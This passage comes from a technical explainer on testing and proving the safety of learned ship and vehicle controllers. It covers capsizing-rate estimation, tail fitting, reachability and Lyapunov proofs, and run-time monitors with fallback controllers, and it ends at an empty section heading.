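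where *ω* is the natural roll frequency in radians per second and *ζ* is the damping as a fraction of the critical value. Take an invented ship with a roll period of 10 seconds, 5% damping and a GM that varies by 40%. Its roll doubles every 22 seconds and grows from 2° to 32° in about a minute and a half. With a variation below 20%, the roll would die out. Changing course or speed also helps, because it changes how often the ship meets a wave.

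Steering matters most in broaching, an uncontrolled turn in following seas. Broaching often begins with surf-riding, in which a wave from behind accelerates the boat to the wave's speed, which is 9.4 metres per second for a wave with a period of 6 seconds. Once the cargo boat is moving with the wave, the rudder can stay weak for much longer than it does when a crest passes. A late correction may not stop the turn, even with the rudder hard over. The turn itself then makes the boat heel just as it comes side-on to the waves.

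### The IMO's layered checks

The IMO's second-generation intact stability criteria cover these dangers. The US National Academies' *Current State of Second Generation Stability Criteria* lists five failure modes: pure loss of stability, parametric roll, surf-riding and broaching, dead ship condition (a ship without power in wind and waves), and excessive accelerations. For each of them, a designer can work through increasingly detailed checks:

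- Level 1 is a short calculation with a large built-in margin.
- Level 2 calculates the ship's behaviour in a range of waves and weights the results by how often those waves occur.
- Direct stability assessment simulates the ship's motion in irregular waves.

A ship that passes a simple check needs no further assessment for that failure mode. One that fails can also rely on operational measures, such as avoiding certain speeds and headings in high waves.

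The level 1 check for broaching passes any ship that is at least 200 metres long, or whose speed divided by √(*g* × length) is no more than 0.3, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The 30-metre cargo boat therefore passes if its speed is no more than 5.1 metres per second, or about 10 knots. The check doesn't involve steering, so its result doesn't depend on how good the controller is.

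The rarity of capsizing makes direct assessment difficult, so the IMO guidelines allow several shortcuts. One is to simulate waves so high that capsizing becomes common, then extrapolate to lower ones. The formula assumes that the logarithm of the mean time to capsizing is linear in 1/*H*<sup>2</sup>, where *H* is the significant wave height, the average height of the highest third of the waves. Suppose the cargo boat capsizes every 2 hours on average in 6-metre seas and every 20 hours in 5-metre seas. Extending the line to 4 metres gives about 1,400 hours. This estimate depends on the assumption that the boat capsizes in the same way at every wave height.

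The criteria are still guidelines, which the IMO's safety committee approved on an interim basis in November 2020, according to DNV GL's *Technical Regulatory News No. 23.2020* (2020). Denmark and the World Shipping Council's *Experiences gained on the use of the Interim guidelines* (2023) describes them as complementary to the mandatory code and applies them to the Maersk Essen, a ship that lost 750 containers in January 2021. In January 2026 an IMO sub-committee considered changes to the mandatory code, but DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)* links these changes to wind propulsion.

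Two teams that follow the guidelines may get different results. *Implementation of the IMO Second Generation Intact Stability Guidelines* (Marlantes, Kim and Hurt, 2021) discusses technical and theoretical ambiguities that came up while two groups were turning the guidelines into software.

### The split-time method

Belenky and colleagues estimate the capsizing rate from simulations in which the ship need not capsize at all. They split the problem into two parts:

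capsizing rate = rate of crossing an intermediate roll angle × probability of capsizing after a crossing.

Ordinary simulations contain many crossings, so the first part is easy to count. For the second part, the program gives the ship an artificial push at each crossing and finds out how large a push would have capsized it. (Multilevel splitting also uses intermediate roll angles, but waits for random waves to carry the ship from one to the next.)

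A simplified ship shows why such a push is informative. Suppose its righting arm rises in a straight line up to an angle *φ*<sub>m</sub>, then falls in a straight line to zero at *φ*<sub>v</sub>. Without waves, a ship that passes *φ*<sub>m</sub> capsizes if its roll rate, the speed at which it is rolling, exceeds

(*δ* + √(*k* *ω*<sup>2</sup> + *δ*<sup>2</sup>)) (*φ*<sub>v</sub> − *φ*<sub>m</sub>).

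Here *δ* is the damping coefficient, and *k* is the slope of the falling part relative to the rising part. In one illustration by Belenky and colleagues, *φ*<sub>m</sub> is 29°, *φ*<sub>v</sub> is 70° and the critical roll rate is 19° per second, so a ship that passes 29° more slowly than that rolls back toward upright.

In real waves the critical roll rate differs at every crossing, and no formula gives it. The program therefore finds it by trial:

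1. Simulate the ship in random waves. Choose an intermediate roll angle that it crosses about 7 to 10 times in half an hour.
2. At each upward crossing, record the roll rate and the rest of the ship's state.
3. Restart the simulation from that state, in the same waves, with a slightly higher roll rate. Keep raising it until the ship capsizes, then lower it slightly to locate the critical value.
4. Subtract the observed roll rate from the critical one. This shortfall shows how far the ship was from capsizing.
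5. Where several crossings follow closely on one another, keep only the smallest shortfall, because the statistics require independent values.
6. Fit a curve to the smallest shortfalls and extend it to zero, where the ship would have capsized without a push.

In the half-hour run in which the righting arm disappeared, the naval hull crossed the intermediate angle of 12° seven times. At six crossings, its roll rate fell short of the critical rate by 0.4 to 0.5 radians per second. At the seventh, just before the 40° roll, it fell short by only 0.125, because the ship was rolling faster than usual and the coming wave had lowered the critical rate from about 0.5 to 0.29. A record of roll angles up to the crossing would not have shown the drop in the critical rate.

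The following example for the cargo boat uses invented numbers. In 200 hours of simulated 4-metre seas, the boat makes 1,000 independent crossings of 15°. At 100 of them, or 0.5 per hour, the shortfall is below 12° per second. These 100 values lie 1.5° per second below that threshold on average. If the tail is exponential, the probability that such a crossing ends in a capsizing is

exp(−12/1.5) = 0.00034.

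The capsizing rate is then 0.5 × 0.00034 = 0.00017 per hour, or about one capsizing every 6,000 hours. If the boat spends *T* hours in such seas, its probability of capsizing is 1 − exp(−0.00017 *T*), which is 0.8% for 50 hours a year. Testers would need about 600,000 simulated hours to estimate the rate with a 10% error by counting capsizings.

The estimate from 200 hours is much less precise. The average of 1.5 comes from 100 values and has a standard error of 10%. Its 95% confidence interval corresponds to capsizing rates between one in 1,600 hours and one in 42,000 hours.

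### Fitting the tail

Extreme value theory provides the curve for the last step. Whatever the distribution of the original data, under fairly broad conditions the values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Let *y* be the distance beyond the threshold. The probability of exceeding *y* is

(1 + *ξ* *y*/*σ*)<sup>−1/*ξ*</sup>,

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. A positive *ξ* gives a heavy tail, in which extreme values are relatively common. As *ξ* approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential exp(−*y*/*σ*). A negative *ξ* gives a tail that ends at −*σ*/*ξ*, so larger values are impossible.

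The result depends very strongly on the shape. The table repeats the cargo-boat example with *y* = 12, *σ* = 1.5 and different shapes.

| Shape *ξ* | Probability of capsizing per crossing below the threshold | Mean time between capsizings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0028 | 700 hours |
| 0 | 0.00034 | 6,000 hours |
| −0.1 | 0.0000001 | 20 million hours |
| −0.125 or lower | 0 | never |

With 100 data points, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish between the first three rows. A lower threshold would add data, but the extra values might not belong to the tail.

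Belenky and colleagues applied the method to two sets of 200 half-hour simulations, each with 800 independent crossings, and compared the results with a rate known from separate validation data. In the second set, the fitted Pareto tail ended before the point of capsizing, so its best estimate of the capsizing rate was zero. Seven of the eight confidence intervals contained the known rate, and the one that missed it was a Pareto interval.

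They prefer to fix *ξ* at zero, because the simplified ship has an exponential tail. This gave narrower intervals that contained the known rate in both sets. The assumption has some support from much larger simulations, in which they adjusted the height of the centre of gravity until the ship capsized often enough to count. In waves from the side, the fitted *ξ* settled near zero. But in waves from behind and to one side, the naval hull's *ξ* kept changing with the threshold, even with 16,000 hours of data and 1,093 capsizings. A hull with flared sides did not show this pattern. An exponential tail is therefore a reasonable assumption for some hulls and headings, but engineers need to check it for each new ship.

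### When the physics changes beyond the data

Extreme value theory cannot detect a physical change that has not affected the data. Suppose the cargo boat's deck edge goes under at 25°, and all its recorded rolls stay below 20°. Below 20°, the righting arm increases almost linearly with roll angle, and the probability that a roll exceeds an angle *a* is about exp(−*a*<sup>2</sup>/(2*s*<sup>2</sup>)), with *s* = 6° in this invented example. Extending the formula to 40° gives about 2 rolls in 10 billion.

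Past 25°, however, the righting arm stops growing and water on the deck may hold the boat down. If one in 20 of the rolls that pass 25° continues to 40°, the true figure is 8 in a million, about 38,000 times higher than the estimate. More records of rolls below 20° would not reveal the error. Belenky and colleagues describe a similar change in their simplified ship, where the tail of the roll-angle distribution becomes heavy near the peak of the righting-arm curve, then light near the angle of vanishing stability.

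The split-time method is less exposed to this problem because the pushed simulations go all the way to capsizing. If the simulator models water on deck, each critical roll rate already includes its effect. But the simulator has to model that effect correctly, and the sampled crossings have to include the relevant kind of wave. If none of them happens while the ship is losing stability on a wave crest, the fitted tail may describe a different and milder danger.

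### What towing tanks add

In a towing tank, real water flows over the deck and waves break, so the results don't depend on a simulator's equations and can be used to check its individual predictions. Belenky and colleagues mention experiments that expose a scale model to a short group of dangerous waves, using a release mechanism to control the model's motion when the group arrives. Engineers can run the same wave group in the simulator and see whether the scale model and the simulated boat both capsize.

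Tanks are much less useful for measuring how often a ship capsizes. To represent the full-size cargo boat travelling at 5 metres per second, the one-tenth scale model must travel at 1.6 metres per second. It reaches the end of a 150-metre tank after 95 seconds, which represents five minutes at sea. The boat in the earlier example capsizes once every 6,000 hours on average, and covering that time would take 72,000 runs. Short runs can also end before parametric roll has had time to build up. Even a perfectly planned test would have the scale effects described earlier, such as too much friction on the hull.

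### Learned course-keeping in waves

Researchers at Istanbul Technical University and the Dutch maritime institute MARIN have trained controllers to hold a ship's course in waves. *A Generalized Reinforcement Learning Based Controller for Course-keeping of Ships in Waves* (Bayezit, Kinaci and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated frigate 142 metres long, starting at 20 knots. The network received the heading error, the rudder angle, and the rate and acceleration of the turn, and it controlled how fast the rudder moved. In training, the waves came from any direction, with significant heights of 1.5 to 5.5 metres and periods of 8.5 to 12.5 seconds.

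The researchers tried three versions of the reward function and trained seven controllers on each for 1,500 episodes of 300 seconds. The first version rewarded only keeping the heading error small, and the controllers overused the rudder and kept overshooting. The second also penalised rudder angle, rudder speed and turning rate, but left a persistent heading error. The third largely removed this error by withholding half of the heading reward until the error was below 5°.

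They tested each controller in 210 simulations of 1,000 seconds, covering five wave directions, two wave heights, three periods and seven phases. The baseline was LQR, a close relative of the LQI controller described earlier. The final learned controllers had lower average heading error than LQR and used less rudder. When LQR was retuned to match the learned controllers' heading error, it needed almost twice as much rudder movement as they did. Much of that movement was a response to individual waves, at about 0.1 Hz in one typical run. After training, the learned controllers mostly did not respond to individual waves.

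Greep, Bayezit and colleagues (2025) compared two learning methods with LQR in *Ship course-keeping in waves using sample-efficient reinforcement learning*. The first, which learned directly from the simulator, again kept a better course with less rudder than LQR. The second also learned a model of the ship's dynamics. According to MARIN's *Ship course keeping in waves using sample efficient RL*, this model supplied hypothetical experience in place of some of the simulation. This cut training time by more than a factor of ten.

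Neither study reports capsizing or broaching. Both report average heading error and total rudder use, and Greep and colleagues also report training time. Bayezit and colleagues included roll in neither the network's inputs nor the reward function. Their tests included waves from behind, but a single broach might not have shown up in the averages.

The researchers would have learned little from counting capsizings, since their 210 runs add up to only 58 hours. A ship that capsizes once in 6,000 hours has about a 1% chance of capsizing in 58. Capsizing would also have been hard for the controller to learn from, because the training algorithm multiplied the value of future rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. If a step lasted 0.2 seconds, as it did in the simulation, a penalty of 1,000 for capsizing would have counted for only about 5 in a rudder decision made ten seconds earlier.

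It is also unclear whether ignoring individual waves is safe in following seas, and only a test that records broaching can settle the question. When the frigate travels at 20 knots, waves with a period of 10.5 seconds coming from directly behind reach it only once every 28 seconds. They therefore turn the ship slowly, so the controllers might respond to these turns after all.

Research on sailing boats has the same gap. Vasconcellos, Araújo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement-learning robotic sailboats*, trained a network to steer a simulated boat around six waypoints and repeated the course 20 times. They report consistent manoeuvres, with small variations caused by the waves, but do not report whether the boat capsized. Even if it never did, the probability of capsizing could still be as high as 14% per run, at 95% confidence.

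### Using these methods with a learned controller

A righting-arm curve depends on the hull and its load, so it is just as valid for a boat with a learned controller. It can rule out a boat like the Captain under any controller, but it cannot show which of two controllers is safer. Tests with critical wave groups also work for learned controllers, provided that the controller steers during the test and testers repeat each wave group from many starting headings and rudder angles.

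The split-time method needs more changes. Testers can put a neural network inside the simulator because the method treats the simulator as a black box, but when they restart a run, they must restore the controller's memory and filters as well as the boat's motion. Belenky and colleagues face a similar difficulty with the water, because the forces on a hull depend partly on the waves the hull made in the preceding seconds.

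Steering also changes what happens after the push. In simulations without steering, a ship that survived returned to its original motion after about 60 seconds, so a capsizing within that time was probably due to the push. When Belenky and colleagues ran an example with a simple rudder controller, the pushed ship followed a different path, met the waves at different times and did not necessarily return to its original motion. They therefore used a fixed time limit, based on how long the roll motion stays correlated with its own past. A learned controller might respond to a push for longer than that, for example by settling on a different heading.

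The push itself may be out-of-distribution. If a sudden jump in roll rate never occurred in training, the network might respond to it differently than to a real wave, and the result would then describe an artificial situation. The boat might also survive a large push but capsize after a smaller one, so testers should try the whole range in small steps instead of assuming a single critical value.

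Roll rate may be the wrong quantity to increase, because a broach begins with a turn, often while the boat is still nearly upright. Testers could instead count how often the boat turns more than 20° off course in following seas, then increase its turning rate until it broaches. But the argument for an exponential tail comes from a simplified model of rolling that has no rudder, so testers cannot assume it also holds for turning under a neural network's control.

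Extrapolating from higher waves is even riskier, because the straight line may join two different kinds of failure. A controller trained only in waves up to 5.5 metres may fail in 8-metre waves for reasons that don't exist at 4 metres, or the rudder may reach its limits at one height but not the other.

Testers can check the extrapolation by raising the simulated boat's centre of gravity, as Belenky and colleagues did, until the boat capsizes every few dozen hours in the same waves with the learned controller steering. They then count the capsizings over several thousand hours and compare the result with split-time estimates from short parts of the record. If the two disagree, the method is unsuitable for that controller. Agreement supports the method, but the boat may still capsize in a different way with its normal centre of gravity.

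## Proofs of safety and fallback controllers

Engineers can try to prove that the boat is safe in every passage, for a given model and a stated limit on the disturbances, instead of testing only a sample of passages. If they can't prove this, they can add a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks the learned controller and switches to a simpler fallback when a limit is near.

### What a proof covers

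Let *x* be the machine's state, *u* = *π*(*x*) the controller's command and *w* the disturbance. A model *f* gives the state one step later, *x*⁺ = *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*). A safety proof shows that the machine cannot reach an unsafe state if it starts in a set *X*<sub>0</sub> and every disturbance belongs to a permitted set *W*. The proof uses no probabilities, so a wave that comes once in a thousand years counts as much as one that comes every day.

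The most direct method is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state that the closed loop can enter. Starting with *R*<sub>0</sub> = *X*<sub>0</sub>, a program computes

*R*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = all *f*(*x*, *π*(*x*), *w*) with *x* in *R*<sub>*k*</sub> and *w* in *W*.

If none of the sets up to *R*<sub>*N*</sub> contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for *N* steps. If one of these sets also lies entirely inside the one before it, every later set does too, so the machine is safe forever.

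A barrier function makes it unnecessary to compute sets. It is a formula *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The engineers have to show that

*h*(*f*(*x*, *π*(*x*), *w*)) ≥ *α* *h*(*x*)

for every safe *x* and every *w* in *W*, with *α* between 0 and 1. The margin *h* can then shrink at each step but never become negative.

A Lyapunov function *V*, the energy-like quantity mentioned earlier, proves that the machine returns to a target state. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it has to fall at every step:

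*V*(*f*(*x*, *π*(*x*))) − *V*(*x*) < 0.

Even if this decrease is proven throughout a region, the machine can leave the region while *V* is still falling. Suppose engineers prove it for rolls up to 40° and roll rates up to 20° per second, with *V* = (roll/40°)<sup>2</sup> + (roll rate/10° per second)<sup>2</sup>. An upright boat rolling at 15° per second has *V* = 2.25. It could swing to 45°, outside the proven region, and stop there with *V* at 1.27. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore certifies only the states with *V* below a level *c*, chosen so that none of them can leave the region in one step. In this example, *c* has to be below 1, so the proof covers an upright boat only at roll rates below 10° per second.

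### A case small enough to check by hand

Consider a machine with a single state variable and the model

*x*⁺ = 1.1*x* + 0.5*u* + *w*, with |*w*| ≤ 0.05.

Without control, *x* moves 10% further from zero at every step. The controller is a network with two neurons, *u* = −ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The engineers want to prove that *x* stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there.

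Interval arithmetic replaces each quantity with its range. The term 1.1*x* lies in [−1.1, 1.1]. The two neurons contribute values in [−1, 0] and [0, 1], so *u* lies in [−1, 1] and 0.5*u* in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding these ranges and the disturbance gives [−1.65, 1.65]. This extends beyond the permitted range, so the calculation proves nothing.

The value 1.65 would require both *x* = 1 and *u* = 1, but at *x* = 1 the network commands −1. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence of *u* on *x*. The network's formula reduces to *u* = −*x* for both positive and negative *x*. Substituting this into the model gives *x*⁺ = 0.6*x* + *w*, which lies in [−0.65, 0.65]. Since every next state is again between −1 and 1, the same argument applies at each later step, and *x* stays in bounds forever.

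The range [−1.65, 1.65] is an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and some the machine can never enter. If an over-approximation stays within the limits, the machine does too, but if it exceeds them, the machine may or may not be safe. The excess also compounds, so after ten steps of interval arithmetic the computed range is about ±119, while the true range has shrunk to ±0.13.

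Case splitting reduces the excess. If the engineers cut [−1, 1] in half and apply interval arithmetic to each piece, the result is [−1.15, 1.15], which is still too wide. With four pieces it is [−0.9, 0.9], which proves the requirement without using *u* = −*x*. They can also split on the neurons. Each ReLU neuron is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and returns zero. Once a program has fixed which neurons are active, the network is a linear formula.

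The computation needed for both kinds of splitting grows quickly. Cutting each of 12 state variables into four gives 16.8 million boxes, and 300 neurons can be active or inactive in about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations. Practical tools therefore split only where the bounds are too loose. Mazouni and colleagues describe one such tool, ProVe, which keeps halving the input ranges until the network's preferred action in each box is unambiguous. It then reports the share of the input space where the network breaks the requirement. This share is not a failure probability, because it doesn't account for how often each input occurs.

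### From ACAS Xu to closed loops

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of advice used a lot of memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges. Reluplex considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. Even so, some proofs took more than a day, and the solver found inputs that violated other properties.

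These proofs cover one network output at a time. Whether two aircraft pass each other safely also depends on the sequence of outputs and on how the pilot responds. The stress tests of ACAS X examined both in simulation. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a closed-loop version of the problem called VerticalCAS, which uses nine networks of 100 neurons each, one for each possible previous instruction.

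In one competition problem, an intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below a descending aircraft, and the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, whichever of the allowed accelerations the pilot chooses. Some tools can't analyse all these choices efficiently, so the competition lets them assume that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved safety for the middle acceleration and found a violation for the unfavourable one. If the networks immediately issue advice to stop descending, the smallest distance is about 103 feet with the middle acceleration and 98 feet with the unfavourable one. The safety proof for the middle acceleration would therefore not hold for a pilot who pulls up 14% less firmly.

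### What the 2026 tools can prove

Verifying VerticalCAS takes less than half a second, but other tasks are harder. The table gives the time three tools needed on the same hardware. "No proof" means the tool could not decide, and a dash means Sasaki and colleagues give no result.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead brakes | 6 | 100 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
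| Wheeled robot reaches a target | 4 | 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| The same, robust training | 4 | 128 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 12 | 192 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 4 | 512 | no proof | – | no proof |

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a controller is to verify. All three tools easily handled the wheeled robot's 500-neuron controller, partly because the robot starts from a very small set of states. The quadrotor starts from a much larger set, which CROWN-Reach had to divide into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range of each of six variables was narrowed to a hundredth of its width, leaving one part in 10<sup>12</sup> of the original volume.

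Long chains of decisions also make proofs harder, because each step can add to the over-approximation. The competition's CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten-second task. CORA proved the requirement only after shrinking every starting range to 40% of its width, which left 2.6% of the original volume. For the docking spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable while the computed reachable set grew out of control, much as the bounds grew to ±119 in the small case. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the non-linear speed limit.

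Developers can train a controller in a way that makes it easier to verify. For the robust version of the obstacle task, training the network on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points made CORA's proof about 180 times faster. A developer who plans to prove safety should probably choose a training method that makes the proof easier, even if the controller performs somewhat worse.

The competition's controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the longest task lasts 40 seconds. The cargo boat's passages last an hour, and its model would need to include roll, heading, speed and rudder angle, their rates of change, and some description of the waves. Sasaki and colleagues report almost the same set of solved and unsolved tasks as in 2025, though JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them.

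### Verified Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov proof holds for all future time, which avoids the problem of long chains. Finding *V* is difficult, so researchers now often train a second neural network to find it. A solver then searches the region for a state where *V* fails to decrease. If it finds one, the developers add that state to the training data and try again. If the solver establishes that no such state exists, this proves that *V* decreases throughout the region.

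*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses a solver called dReal to check a network that holds an iron ball in a magnetic field. The machine has three state variables, and dReal certified the conditions throughout the chosen region. A separate numerical check suggested that the controller also works from starting states outside the certified set.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) replaces dReal with α,β-CROWN, a tool specialised for neural networks. The tool splits the region into pieces and looks for counterexamples where its bounds are worst. The method leaves out a set of states that it can't verify. The small case suggests why such a gap can appear near the target. With *V* = *x*<sup>2</sup>, *V* falls under the worst disturbance only while |*x*| is above 0.125. Closer to zero, a push of 0.05 can outweigh the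 controller's correction, so engineers can prove only that the machine reaches that neighbourhood and stays there.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) focuses on disturbances and allows their limit to depend on the state. It reports that running the splitting on graphics processors made verification much faster on six simulated systems. The computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables, which the paper identifies as an open problem. Sampling trajectories at random works in any number of dimensions, but the rule of three then limits how low a failure rate the samples can establish.

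### When the sea exceeds the bound

The main objection to a safety proof is that it holds only for the assumed model and disturbance limit. If the limit is a 4-metre wave and a 5-metre wave arrives, the proof no longer applies. Engineers can partly answer this objection by finding how far the assumptions can stretch before the proof fails. In the small case, *x* stays in bounds as long as |*w*| is at most 0.4, eight times the stated limit. With the original limit, *x* would also stay in bounds if the controller lost 70% of its effect. These proven safety margins are more useful to an assessor than the bare statement that the machine is safe.

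They don't help if the model has the wrong form. Sasaki and colleagues report a pendulum controller that three tools verified and a fourth, immrax, showed to be unsafe. Both findings are correct, because the three tools modelled a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, while immrax assumed that it reacts continuously. A proof for the boat could be wrong in the same way if its model left out water on deck. A solver would not detect the omission, because it checks only the equations it is given. Only the comparison with physical trials described earlier addresses this kind of error.

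The disturbance limit is a separate problem, because for real waves and sensor noise there may be no limit that is both certain and small enough to be useful. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, replace the limit with a probability. The barrier condition may now fail with probability *δ* at each step:

*P*[*h*(*f*(*x*, *π*(*x*), *w*)) ≥ *α* *h*(*x*)] ≥ 1 − *δ*.

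The machine then stays safe for *H* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *δ*)<sup>*H*</sup>. It cannot stay safe forever if the noise is unbounded, because a large enough disturbance will eventually arrive.

Suppose *w* in the small case is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. From *x* = 1, the worst permitted state, only a disturbance above 0.4 pushes *x* out of bounds. The probability of this is 3.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is *δ* for *α* = 0. The guaranteed probability of staying in bounds is then 96.9% for 1,000 steps, but only 4% for 100,000. The real machine does far better because the formula treats every step as if the machine were in its worst state, while *x* actually settles to a standard deviation of 0.125 and hardly ever comes near 1.

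For rare failures, the result depends almost entirely on what the engineers know about the disturbance. An hour's passage with a decision every five seconds has 720 steps. To guarantee a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per passage, *δ* has to be about 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Mestres and colleagues give a condition that uses only the mean and variance of *h*(*x*⁺) − *α* *h*(*x*). With this *δ*, the mean would have to be about 8,500 standard deviations above zero, which no boat will achieve. If the engineers know the quantity is normally distributed, 5.6 standard deviations are enough. Probabilistic barrier functions therefore overcome the objection about the limit, but they require a reliable model of the tail, which raises all the difficulties described earlier.

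Mestres and colleagues also assume that the disturbance has the same distribution at every step, whatever happened before. High waves tend to come in groups, so a boat that has just met one is more likely to meet another. To satisfy the assumption, engineers would have to include the recent waves in the state, which makes the proof larger.

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) take the error limits from data. Their robots plan from camera images with a learned model, and the researchers measure the model's errors on transitions held back from training. To keep the probability of failure over *T* steps to at most *δ*, they rank these errors and choose a limit that covers all but a fraction *δ*/*T* of them. For the boat's passage this takes about 72 million recorded transitions. With fewer, the formula returns an infinite limit, which has the advantage of making the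 failure obvious.

The guarantee also requires errors in operation to resemble those in the recorded data. Nath and colleagues keep the planned motion within a region that the data cover. That prevents the robot from steering into unfamiliar situations, but the weather can still expose a boat to conditions the data don't cover. Errors recorded in 2-metre waves are weak evidence about the errors that would occur in breaking waves.

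### Switching to a fallback

A simple fallback controller is often much easier to prove safe than a large neural network. A run-time monitor can therefore let the learned controller operate the machine for as long as the fallback could still bring the machine to safety. Engineers call this combination of a high-performance controller, a verified simple one and a switch between them the Simplex architecture.

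The switching rule depends on the recoverable set, the set of states from which the fallback keeps the machine safe under every permitted disturbance. The monitor accepts a command only if the next state is certain to be in that set. Otherwise, the fallback takes over while the current state is still recoverable. By repeating this argument at each step, engineers can prove the whole system safe without analysing the network.

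The small machine shows why the switch to the fallback has to come well before the safety limit. Its commands now range from −1 to 1, its learned controller is unverified, and *x* must stay between −5 and 5. The fallback's command is −*x*, limited to ±1. At *x* = 4.5 the fallback can just keep *x* from rising, because the worst next state is 4.95 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 4.5. At 4.6 the worst next state is 4.61, and a persistent disturbance can carry *x* past 5 even with the fallback pushing back at full force, so a monitor that waited until *x* reached 5 would switch too late to guarantee safety.

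If the monitor can check each command before it takes effect, the learned controller can operate up to 4.5. If the monitor has access only to the state, it must assume the worst possible command and switch to the fallback controller at 3.59. One more step of delay in switching lowers this threshold to 2.76. Monitors that are slow or can't check commands therefore exclude much of the range in which the learned controller could have been useful.

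*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) uses a predictive rule in a motorway simulator. The monitor simulates the proposed command several steps ahead and rejects it if any predicted state breaks a safety limit or makes the journey impossible to complete. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. This rule is weaker than the recoverable-set rule because it doesn't separately check that the fallback would succeed.

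### Correcting each command

A safety filter changes the learned controller's command only as much as necessary. Suppose the small machine is at *x* = 4.2 and the learned controller commands +0.2. A monitor would switch to the fallback, which commands −1. A filter would command −0.34, the nearest value that keeps the worst next state at 4.5. The filter interferes less with the learned controller, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and its model of the machine has to be accurate up to the edge of the recoverable set.

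Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, tested a predictive safety filter on a simulated 24-kilogram model of a supply ship. Every half second, the filter looks for a sequence of 50 commands that meets these conditions:

- The first command is as close as possible to the one that the learned controller proposed.
- The predicted ship keeps a safe distance from obstacles for the next 25 seconds.
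- At the end of that time, the ship is in a state from which a simple control law can keep it safe indefinitely.

The last condition serves the same purpose as the recoverable set. Without it, the filter could accept a course that is safe for 25 seconds and ends just in front of a rock.

In three kinds of random scenario, the learned controller alone avoided collisions in 98, 96 and 95 of 100 runs. With the filter, it avoided them in every run. In a scenario with recorded ship traffic near Trondheim, the filter reduced the collision rate from 17% to zero. The comparison somewhat favors the filter, which received the positions and speeds of other ships, while the unfiltered controller relied on its distance sensor. Also, with no collisions in 100 runs, the upper bound on the collision rate is still 3%.

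In the hardest scenarios, the filter failed to prevent one collision in a narrow fjord entrance and two in 100 runs among small islands. In the fjord, the filter had predicted that a nearby ship would hold its course, but the ship turned towards the boat when they were close. Because the filter makes the smallest possible correction, it does not change the command until the last moment at which a collision is still avoidable. A small prediction error then leaves the boat without enough room to avoid the collision.

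The proof behind the filter also has gaps. Vaaler and colleagues proved the final condition only for a linearised model of the ship, and they recommend checking it against the full equations. They limited simulated environmental forces to about 20% of maximum thrust. They also let the solver break the distance limits, with a penalty, so that it would always return a command. A returned command is therefore not necessarily safe. The model describes only motion in the horizontal plane, so the filter could not have prevented a capsizing.

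Training with a filter can leave the controller dependent on it. Vaaler and colleagues trained a controller with the filter on and no penalty for approaching obstacles. When they switched the filter off, only 23% of the controller's runs were free of collisions. Penalizing every correction by the filter during training raised this to 94%. Developers should also test the learned controller without its filter to find out how much the system's safety depends on the filter.

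### ASTM F3269 and the F-16

ASTM International published F3269, an aviation standard for this kind of design, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard describes how to bound the behaviour of an aircraft function that is too complex for conventional assurance methods, such as a neural network. A safety monitor checks the aircraft against set limits, and a switch passes control to one or more recovery functions when necessary. Developers must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions to the level the hazard requires, but can provide weaker evidence for the complex function.

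The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began to field in 2014, works on the same principle, although it guards against errors by a human pilot. It continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted recovery would only just clear the ground, the system takes control. Its designers ranked three aims: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. The system therefore acts very late, because pilots would switch it off if it interrupted low flying too often.

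By 2021 its operators credited it with saving about ten aircraft, including some whose pilots had lost consciousness. This is strong evidence that a monitor with an automatic recovery can work in service, but much weaker evidence about how often the system fails. Ten successes in ten activations are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% per activation, and a list of rescued aircraft omits the times when the system should have acted but didn't.

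### Where monitors fail

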